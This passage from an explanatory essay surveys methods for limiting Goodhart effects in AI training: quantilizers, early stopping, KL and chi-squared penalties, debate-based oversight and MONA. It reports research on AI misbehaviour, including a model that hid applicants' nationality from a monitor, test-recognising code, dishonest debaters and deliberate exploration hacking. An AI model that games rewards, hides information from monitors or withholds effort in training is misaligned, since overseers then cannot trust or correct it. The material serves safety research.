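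Neth objects that people who could measure every feature would hardly need a proxy. Here the designers would have to measure well-being, which they left out of the proxy because it was hard to measure, and keep it constant whenever the proxy omitted it.

Neth also considers a less demanding strategy, which is to stop optimising whenever things get worse, look for a better proxy and start again. People then need to know only whether V is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear years after its cause, and V may fall for unrelated reasons such as a natural disaster. The strategy also requires a system that lets people stop it.

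*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues for learning people's preferences continuously, because its lower bound on information applies only to objectives that designers fix in advance. If the objective can change, designers can react to what they see the system do, and the system can ask them about outcomes it is unsure of and learn more about their wishes from its surroundings.

A system that is uncertain about its goal could need far less information from its designer. In the earlier illustration with a billion groups of outcomes, only one of which would turn out to be possible, the designer had to supply about 4 billion bits in advance. Once the system knows which group is possible, about 10 bits are enough to identify a safe outcome in it. But the designer's answers have to be right, even if the outcomes are strange and the system understands them far better than the designer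 does. The answers also have to come before the system does anything irreversible, and the paper does not prove that they would.

### A guarantee for repaired rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do prove guarantees for one way of repairing a proxy. Their method needs a reference policy and repeats four steps:

1. Train a system to maximise the current proxy.
2. Ask people to compare examples of its behaviour with examples of the reference policy.
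3. Learn a correction that makes the proxy agree with their answers, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high.
4. Add the correction to the original proxy and train again.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns points by triggering a sensor without cleaning anything. People prefer the household's ordinary cleaning to this, so the correction lowers the reward for triggering the sensor, and the next robot has to do something else.

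The researchers' guarantee limits the average shortfall from the best policy, and this limit roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The guarantee applies only to a variant that also searches for the most informative comparisons. That variant is impractical in complex environments, so the researchers tested a simpler version that the guarantee does not cover.

They prove something else about the simpler version. If a round of repair leaves the system's behaviour unchanged, that behaviour is at least as good as the reference policy, as measured by V. The guarantee therefore rules out a loss relative to a known way of behaving, but the result may still be far from the best possible. The theorem does not show that the behaviour will ever stop changing, and its premises are demanding:

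- People never make a mistake in a comparison. They judge each example by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones.
- They compare every example of the system's behaviour with every example of the reference policy, and there are finitely many of each.
- The repaired proxy agrees with all their answers, and training finds the policy that maximises it.

The first premise matters most for Goodhart's law, because it means that people's comparisons are a perfect guide to V. If the robot hid rubbish well enough to fool people, they might prefer that to actual cleaning, and the repair would reinforce the error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues concede that this premise is strong and that it is unclear whether people would judge whole examples this way.

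The tests used simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and a small gardening task. A program that knew the true reward stood in for the human judges and made occasional random errors. In all four environments, the repaired proxy led to better behaviour than the reference policy, even though the premises did not fully hold. Further training on the finished proxy did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but it eventually made the patient's treatment worse in the insulin simulation.

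## Does limiting how hard a system optimises give a guarantee?

Designers who cannot make a proxy perfect can still limit how hard a system optimises it. Much of the harm in the earlier examples came only with strong optimisation pressure. Cross and colleagues conclude from their results on catastrophic proxies that designers should limit this pressure and not rely solely on training before deployment. Several methods for doing so come with proofs, but each proof requires some knowledge of how wrong the proxy is or how safe ordinary behaviour is, and each method sacrifices some performance.

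### Quantilizers

An AI system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash if crashes were profitable. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, proposed a design called the quantilizer that would be less likely to choose such a plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

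A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution, D, such as the trades a human might make, weighted by how likely she is to make them. It ranks these actions by the proxy, U, and picks at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 1, it copies the human. As q shrinks, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action she might take.

The guarantee takes three steps to derive:

1. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D. The quantilizer drops all the others and divides these probabilities by q so that they sum to one. Its probability of taking any action a, written Q(a), is therefore at most D(a)/q.
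2. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that U fails to count, and suppose that c(a) is never negative.
3. Multiply each action's probability by its harm and add up the results:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected uncounted harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the system simply copied the human.

If the human has one chance in 10,000 of making a trade that crashes the market, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 is at most 100 times as likely to make that trade, so the risk is at most 1%. The risk is that high only if the trade scores in the top 1%. This limit holds even if nobody knows which trade it is or why U overrates it.

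This also helps with the proxy that passed a strict accuracy test despite having a thin spike at the worst state. If D is uniform over all states, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 lands on that spike at most 3% of the time, however high the spike is, while a strong enough Boltzmann optimiser lands there almost every time.

The price is a lower score. If scores under D are normally distributed, the trade-off for the one-in-10,000 disaster is as follows.

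| Fraction, q | Average score (standard deviations above the human's average) | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the possible risk brings less improvement than the one before. A 1% risk might be acceptable if the disaster is a bad week of trading, but not if it is the end of civilisation.

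*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the guarantee in terms of the true objective, V. If the uncounted harm averages at most k under D, the quantilizer's average V is at least its average U minus k/q. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. A strategy that is more than 1/q times as likely as the human to take some action risks a larger loss, because all the harm might lie in that action. Among the strategies that stay within this cap, the quantilizer scores highest. A strategy that might do something the human would never do has no guarantee, because the harm from that action does not enter the average under D.

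A system that optimises less hard can lose only a little performance if good options are plentiful. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a system that can stay in any state and observes a reward between 0 and 1, which is wrong in a few corrupt states. The system picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least δ. Under the paper's assumptions, these make up at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states.

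Suppose one state in 10,000 is corrupt and δ is 0.99. At most one in a hundred of the eligible states is then corrupt, so the system earns at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98% of the maximum. Under the same conditions, a maximiser can earn almost nothing. Picking at random helps because the corrupt states may be the ones a maximiser would choose, but it would make no difference if the corrupt states were randomly distributed.

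### Where the quantilizer's bound weakens

The derivation assumes that U leaves out only harms. If U also leaves out benefits, the harms and benefits can cancel out under D but not in the quantilizer's choices. Suppose half the human's actions do 100 units of uncounted good and the other half do 100 units of uncounted harm. Their average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. MIRI reports a limit of this kind from Taylor's paper, where quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

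Carey extends the bound to cases where each action can have uncounted benefits of up to b, which lowers the guaranteed V by a further b × (1/q − 1). If b is 100 and q is 0.5, this equals 100, the loss in the example. He also shows that if uncounted harms have a limit but uncounted benefits do not, either maximising U or copying the human has a better guarantee than limiting optimisation. If neither has a limit, only copying has any guarantee.

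Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because the bound on risk loosens with each choice. Suppose a disaster requires one particular trade on each of three days, and the human has a 1% chance of making each one, so a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. If each trade scores in the top 1% on its day, a system that quantilizes every day's choice with a q of 0.01 is certain to make all three. For T separate choices the bound is (1/q)^T times the human's risk, which soon becomes too large to guarantee anything.

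A designer can restore the original bound by making the system choose a whole plan at once from the top 1% of human plans, but this reduces the benefit because few human plans consist entirely of excellent decisions. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent decisions with normally distributed scores. Plans in the top 1% are on average only about 0.27 standard deviations better than the mean per decision, compared with 2.67 if the system quantilizes each decision separately.

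The bound's usefulness also depends on D. If the human had a one in 50 chance of crashing the market, the limit on the quantilizer's chance of doing so would be 200% for a q of 0.01, which rules out nothing. A model trained to imitate people might misestimate how often they do dangerous things. Even a perfect model might give nearly all the probability to one action, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from.

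Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, approximates a quantilizer. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under D. This is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. But the system has to generate n answers for every choice. Training a system to behave like a quantilizer directly is harder, and a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls it an open problem.

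A system satisfied with a good enough score might also build a maximiser to get it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under the reference distribution D. That argument has weakened as people have delegated more work to AI systems, because a distribution based on their behaviour will include a lot of delegation.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. A car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, though it was supposed to reach the finish line. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective.

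However, the quantilizers did clearly better than simple copying of the human demonstrations with the hopping robot, but somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied, because the proxy's only error there was leaving out a harm. The bound limits the damage relative to human behaviour, but it does not guarantee better performance than the humans'.

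### Stopping before the true objective falls

A designer can also optimise in the usual way but stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why V rises and then falls, and uses it to derive a stopping rule.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so U and V each rise fastest in a fixed direction. Let θ be the angle between these directions. If θ is zero, U and V rank all policies identically.

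Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises U fastest. If θ is less than 90 degrees, V rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face, where the policy has stopped taking some action and cannot take it any less. The path then follows the face in whichever direction still raises U, and V may fall along the way. The path may reach many more faces, and V could start to fall at any of them.

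The stopping rule follows from the angles. Suppose the path now makes an angle φ with U's direction, so that U rises at cos φ times its full rate. In the worst case, V's direction is at an angle of φ + θ to the path, and V falls if this exceeds 90 degrees. That is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ, so training should stop as soon as

(rise in U) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (full rate at which U can rise)

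The theorem guarantees that V does not fall before U's rate of increase drops to a certain fraction of its full rate, for any V within an angle θ of U. Training can continue until that fraction is 17% if θ is 10 degrees, 50% if it is 30 degrees, and 87% if it is 60 degrees. If U's rate of increase only declines, as it does when training always takes the steepest path, this is also the best point on the path to stop for the worst such V.

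Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with random rewards. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. In the four-fifths of cases where V would not have fallen anyway, stopping early could not improve the result. The losses were smaller when θ was small.

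The rule also requires an upper limit on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of V. If the estimate is too high, training stops too soon, but V still never falls. If it is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

Suppose a robot chooses among a million actions, half worth 1 and half worth −1, and U matches V on all of them except one. That action is worth −40, but U scores it 2, the highest of all. The angle θ between U and V is only about 2.4 degrees. With the correct angle, the rule would stop training when the robot was choosing almost evenly among the good actions. But designers who checked 10,000 actions at random would have a 99% chance of missing the bad one. They would then estimate that θ was zero, the rule would never stop training, and the robot would learn to take the worst action. The proof assumes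 that the size of the error is known, so it doesn't protect designers who don't know the error exists.

### Staying near a reference policy

Developers often train language models with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The system maximises

E[U] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy and β is the weight on the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each outcome by e^(U/β), so it is a Boltzmann optimiser with a pressure of 1/β. In the junction example, a β of 0.05 would be beneficial, while a β of 0.01 would almost always crash the trains. The penalty limits the pressure but does not itself indicate what limit is safe.

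A limit on KL divergence is also weaker than a quantilizer's cap. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from its reference distribution of at most log 100, or about 4.6. If the reference distribution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's risk is at most 1%. Another policy with the same KL divergence could have a risk of 57%. KL divergence is an average over everything the policy does, so a policy can become much more likely to take one rare action if it stays close to the reference elsewhere.

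Kwa and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the error in U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any score M, however high, and any distance ε, however small, there is then a policy with

E[U] > M and KL(π ‖ π₀) < ε

Suppose the error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x². One policy follows the reference 99.99% of the time and otherwise picks options with errors above a billion. Its KL divergence from the reference is below 0.005, but its average score is about 200,000 higher. If the error were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a KL divergence of 50.

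No value of β prevents this, because U can rise without limit while the penalty stays small. If V is bounded, a policy this close to the reference achieves almost the same V as the reference does, however high its U. But training need not find a policy that stays so close. A policy that always picked options with enormous errors would incur a somewhat larger penalty and score far higher on U, and if those options were also harmful, V could collapse.

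Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of V, relaxing the penalty can achieve arbitrarily high V, though they doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent. A designer can also rule out heavy tails by capping U. The negative theorem then no longer applies, but the danger remains, as in the railway junction example, where U never exceeded 1.

### A penalty based on correlation

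Laidlaw and colleagues use a different penalty, for which they can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy if the proxy has a known correlation, r, with V under that policy. The penalty measures distance by the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is calculated by taking the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the reference does it, subtracting one, squaring the result and averaging over the reference policy's behaviour. Squaring heavily penalises large increases in rare behaviour. Their method also compares how often the policies encounter each situation, so it counts small changes in action that lead to new situations.

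The bound is easiest to derive if U and V are both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. U then equals r × V plus √(1 − r²) × W, where W is the part of U that is uncorrelated with V. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows that a change of policy can raise the average of W by at most √χ². Whatever remains of the gain in U must come from V, so

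gain in V ≥ [gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the system to maximise U minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

In the cleaning example, the household tosses a coin for each room, which gives an average V of 2.75 and a correlation of 0.91. The household cleans all three rooms one time in eight, so χ² is 7 for a robot that always cleans all three. The gain in U is 1.73 standard deviations and the amount to subtract is 1.11. The bound therefore guarantees a V of at least 3.9, while the actual V is 5.5.

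The robot could also trigger its sensor ten times, which would give U = 10 and V = 0. The household never does this, so χ² is infinite and the penalty rules it out. If the household did it by accident once in a thousand times, always doing it would raise U by 9.4 standard deviations but incur a penalty of 16.6, so the method would still select cleaning.

The bound also rules out the heavy-tail trick. The correlation is defined only if U has a finite variance, and a policy can then raise the average of U by at most √χ² standard deviations. A policy with a small χ² divergence from the reference therefore cannot get an enormous score.

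*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published in April 2026, starts from the same assumption about correlation but trains the system against every reward function consistent with it. For each policy, the method works out which of these functions would make the policy look worst, then improves the policy against that one. The resulting guarantee, with U and V rescaled as before, is

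gain in V ≥ r × (gain in U) − √((1 − r²) × (χ² − (gain in U)²))

For the robot that cleans every room, this raises the guaranteed V from 3.9 to 4.0. Both bounds guarantee an improvement exactly when the gain in U exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). The newer bound gives a more accurate figure for the worst case, which matters when a system has to choose among policies.

In all five simulated environments tested, the new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. This is partly expected because the new method trains for the worst case directly. Its average results were also higher and more consistent across a wide range of correlations between U and V, which is more informative. A second version assumes that V is a weighted sum of known features. This lets designers see which weights would hurt a policy most, but they need to have listed everything that matters.

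Both methods need an estimate of r. Designers can get one from ordinary behaviour, but rare situations can distort it, as they can with θ. The guarantee also covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows. For any other behaviour, the worst reward consistent with the correlation can be arbitrarily bad.

### How much capability is enough?

These methods all assume that some limited amount of optimisation is worth having. Goldilocks' law, from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, is a general theorem to this effect. The agent starts from P₀, an even mixture of the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment or about what people want. It then chooses a new mixture of policies, P, to maximise

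λ × E[U] − KL(P ‖ P₀)

so a higher λ means more optimisation pressure. Suppose there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the policies in P₀ might turn out to be better than others. Then for any positive amount of information about V, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and some λ above zero at which the expected V is higher than it would be without the agent.

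Any proxy U whose covariance with V under P₀ is positive, however small, helps at first, because V changes at a rate equal to that covariance when λ is tiny. In Karwowski and colleagues' explanation, V also rises at first, until the path reaches a face.

The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but not how to find them or how large the benefit is. With very little information, the benefit could be negligible. A designer could raise λ gradually and watch V, but would need to measure V accurately and have enough warning to stop. In the spike example, a designer who doubled the pressure after a near-perfect result would have caused serious harm.

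### Can a system exploit the limit?

Yudkowsky calls limits of this kind mild optimisation. Arbital describes mild optimisation as a direct attack on the central difficulty of Goodhart's Curse. But it also says that a flawed definition of "mild" may have a loophole that allows a lot of optimisation, and that the curse may select for that loophole. It adds that a version that works most of the time could still prevent some disasters.

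The warning applies more strongly to systems that maximise U minus a penalty, because they are still maximisers and search for policies that score well and seem close to the reference. If such a system uses a learned model to estimate a policy's distance from the reference, it will tend to find policies whose distance the model underestimates. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* calls accurate estimates of how often a policy encounters each situation pivotal for robustness.

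A quantilizer samples from D and then ranks what it has drawn, so it does not search for flaws in D. Its weakness lies in how a single action is defined. "Run this program" may be an ordinary action for an engineer, but the program could itself be a powerful maximiser, in which case one mild choice would have extreme consequences. The theorem still limits how often the quantilizer does this relative to how often the engineer would, but that is little protection if engineers run such programs every day.

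### Who would accept the lost performance?

An electricity company might accept a limit that reduces reward, because its present practices work, a blackout would be very costly, and an AI system slightly better than its engineers would still be worth having. Karwowski and colleagues likewise recommend early stopping mainly where it is essential to avoid a fall in V. A company whose competitors do not limit their systems has less reason to give up 10% to 44% of the reward, especially if most of its systems would have been fine without the limit. The people who decide whether to limit a system may also not be the ones harmed if it fails.

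The sacrifice is greatest for the work that people most want advanced AI to do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes the great promise of superintelligence as doing things that humans do not know how to do, such as curing cancer. Suppose a human researcher would write down a cure by chance once in a trillion attempts. A quantilizer likely to find it would need a q of about one in a trillion, and the bound would then allow it to cause any disaster that the researcher had at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing.

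## Does better human supervision close the gap?

People may be unable to check work that no human could have produced, such as a new cure for cancer. If they rate it anyway, their ratings become the proxy, U, and training rewards whatever they approve of, including mistakes they don't notice. *Scalable oversight* refers to attempts to keep human ratings close to the true objective, V, as AI systems become more capable than the people judging them. The best-known proposal, debate, uses a second AI system to expose flaws that the human judge would miss. Another proposal trains a system to take only steps whose value the judge can see in advance.

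### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues think needs testing in each setting.

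A debate can settle a question far too large for the judge to work through. In one example, the debaters count prime numbers. Suppose there are 172 primes up to 1,024 and Alice says there are 173. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice has to split that half again, and so on. The table shows some of the steps.

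| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 993 to 1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 1,001 to 1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 only | 1 | 0 |

After ten splits, Alice has to claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge finds that it equals 7 × 143 and rules for Bob. The judge has checked ten additions and one number instead of 1,024 numbers, and 40 splits would be enough for a range of a trillion numbers. If Alice had given the true answer, 172, Bob would have had no winning reply, so she does best to tell the truth.

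Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory. They consider a judge with a practical amount of time, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every question a computer could answer with a practical amount of memory, however long it took. Any such question has an equivalent of the form

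∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

Alice has a winning strategy exactly when she can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can respond with another, and so on, until the judge, H, says yes to the question q.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who decides the final step correctly. The formal target, T, is the verdict that perfect debaters would get from this particular judge. Imperfect play creates a gap between U and T, and the judge's errors create a gap between T and V.

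Better debaters can therefore make it more certain that a bad judge's errors will decide the result. Suppose the judge tests whether a number is prime by dividing it only by 2, 3 and 5. This judge is wrong about 103 of the 1,024 numbers, including 1,001. Bob can defeat any count other than 275, so 275 is now the winning answer, 60% above the correct count of 172.

### Judges who can be swayed

People make subtler mistakes than this. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side tried to exploit a bias by using logical fallacies, jargon, extra length or an early claim that anchors the reader. Each of 369 people judged one debate. These tactics moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9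 to 14.2).

The researchers had kept only slanted debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect, but training also selects for whatever sways the judge. A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues rewrote only the slanted side's speeches. The opponent therefore never pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon, which is what debate relies on an opponent to do. The experiment shows that style affects verdicts, but it doesn't show whether an opponent who could respond would correct the effect.

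*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* reports that in earlier experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had little or no such advantage. A superhuman system may differ from its judge mainly in how well it reasons, and these results give less reason to expect debate to help in that case.

### Obfuscated arguments

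Bob won the argument about primes because he knew which half of the range contained the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that debaters often lack this knowledge. They had tested debate with people in all the roles and fixed several problems. For example, to stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, they let opponents question a saved copy of the debater who had made it. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong and neither can find the faulty step.

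Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime, although nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. They do not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. However, they could construct less recognisable ones for every physics question they were studying.

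The dishonest debater keeps choosing subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right but have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. After ten of these, about five are likely to be false, which makes it easy to support a false conclusion, even if the debater doesn't know which five are false.

The judge then sees a long argument, with one debater saying it probably has no serious flaw and the other saying it probably does. The judge would see the same thing if a dishonest debater were attacking a sound argument. If one of an argument's thousand steps is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely only on arguments that are small enough for such checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

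This problem does not arise in the complexity theorem, which assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the false step. Real debaters will sometimes miss it, so training may reward Alice for arguments that are hard to check instead of true ones.

### Paying for calibrated doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob does not have to find the flaw:

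1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that they are true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

In each round, Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's earlier probability is from what his new ones imply. She gains on average if she is right about the direction of the error and loses if she is wrong. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities.

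Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way again, his next estimate will be off by about one point. She earns little because she cannot find the flaw either. In code review, Bob might be unable to find a bug but could still doubt a program until Alice supplied enough tests.

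The guarantee depends on how sensitive the argument is to small doubts. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. About 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. For that to be certain, each would need about a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because if exactly one unknown step is wrong, the proof is certain to fail even though each step has only a 1% chance of being the faulty one.

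Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate of d rounds:

- If Alice answers honestly, knows the answer to every subclaim and uses a stable argument, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to P(her answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin that he can shrink by using more computing power.

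The limit on a dishonest Alice's reward holds even if her argument is unstable. The method needs stable arguments only so that an honest Alice can win. If every argument she can find for a true claim is unstable, the claim is rejected, which makes the method less useful but is not in itself dangerous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical steps, which tend to be unstable, and keeping debate for less exact evidence.

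The method may still take a lot of computation. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. For five rounds, that is about a thousand debates if ρ is 4 and ten billion if ρ is 100. The bound on Bob's computing power also contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 160,000 for five. These are worst-case figures, so the actual requirements may be lower.

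An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which made the main result wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the error. The result concerns average rewards, so it does not guarantee a correct verdict in every debate. It reduces the gap between training and ideal play, but it assumes the human judge's final decision is correct and so does not address the judge's errors.

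*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when verdicts are correct, a debater can often win with accurate claims chosen to serve another purpose. For example, a system with several sound arguments that a bridge is safe could consistently use the ones that make a particular supplier look good. Checks for persistent bias across rounds can limit this, but a system rewarded only for the verdict has no reason to avoid it.

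### What a safety case based on debate would need

The UK AI Security Institute's sketch is the fullest attempt to state what developers would have to show before relying on debate. It concerns an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and produces a paper before developers reset the data centre. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments, so its aim is correct answers, not everything people want. This makes T much easier to specify but leaves open how far honest answers would lead to good actions.

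The sketch has four main claims, which appear in bold in the table with the parts that support them.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Training has taught both debaters to play nearly as well as possible** | | |
| Efficient models that play this well exist | A theorem | Largely proved for prover-estimator debate |
| Training has stopped producing improvements | Training results and sample answers | Testable |
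| Neither debater is avoiding a better strategy | No reliable method yet | Assumed |
| **2. Debaters who play this well are mostly correct** | | |
| The result matches a debate that explores every argument | A theorem | Proved for stable arguments |
| A debate that explored every argument would find the truth | Theoretical arguments | Assumed |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates | Testable where the answer is known |
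| The model that stands in for the judges is faithful to them | Tests of whether it could deceive people | Testable, perhaps not for very capable models |
| Small errors in subclaims do not change the conclusion | None given | Assumed |
| **3. The error rate stays low during use** | Continued training, correctly configured | Testable |
| **4. A few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm** | Analysis of possible attacks and a calculation | Partly testable |

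The assumption that neither debater avoids a better strategy is a major gap. A system might deliberately avoid a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Training could then stabilize without reaching ideal play. One proposed check is to sample many answers from a trusted model and estimate how much improvement further exploration should bring, but the Institute's researchers say they do not know how to get robust guarantees.

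The fourth claim depends on more than the error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires five bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in 270 contains five or more. But the same error rate could also mean five bad actions in every fifth run and none in the rest. The sketch assumes that errors may be coordinated in the worst way, so developers would need a limit on the number of bad actions in each run as well as an average error rate.

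To catch false results, the developers would debate each paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. If each debate independently had a one in ten chance of missing a false result, three debates would all miss it one time in a thousand. But if the judge has a blind spot that covers the result, all three debates could miss it every time.

The Institute's researchers conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Feakins and colleagues object to judging only the finished system. Their objection applies less to this sketch than to most safety cases, because the sketch's argument depends on how developers train the system and requires them to keep training it during use. The sketch also identifies what evidence is missing, which gives researchers specific problems to work on.

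### Approving each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach. Instead of helping the judge to understand a clever plan, they remove the system's incentive to learn plans that the judge would not understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. Their method rewards it only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval:

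ordinary objective = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA objective = reward now + approval now

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be, without seeing its results. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only where the overseer can understand why an action should help.

In one experiment, a language model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. The sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it 100%, so a system that secretly passed on the nationality could score higher.

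The following invented scores show why the two methods lead to different behaviour.

| First step | Approval now | Later reward | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Summary that hints at nationality | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hint. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the ratio of debt to income as very low. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned of an extremely low margin. It scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, yet the monitor penalized it by less than 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply.

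The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its performance. Both models had the same monitor and rewards, so the improvement did not come from better detection. This is strong evidence that the mechanism can work, but only for a task with two steps and a known shortcut.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA system has no incentive, when choosing an action, to influence later states or rewards. The theorem concerns the incentives that training creates, so it does not rule out harmful plans that the model learned earlier or finds by chance. MONA training also leaves an incentive to influence the approval itself.

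### Where the approval signal fails

MONA cannot prevent a trick that takes only one step. In another task, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It could cheat in the second step alone by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, but even a short step by a very capable system might be hard to evaluate.

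The approval also has to come from judging the plan, not its results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model went on to make, the hints about nationality returned. The more accurately this kind of approval predicts the reward, the more closely it reproduces the reward's errors.

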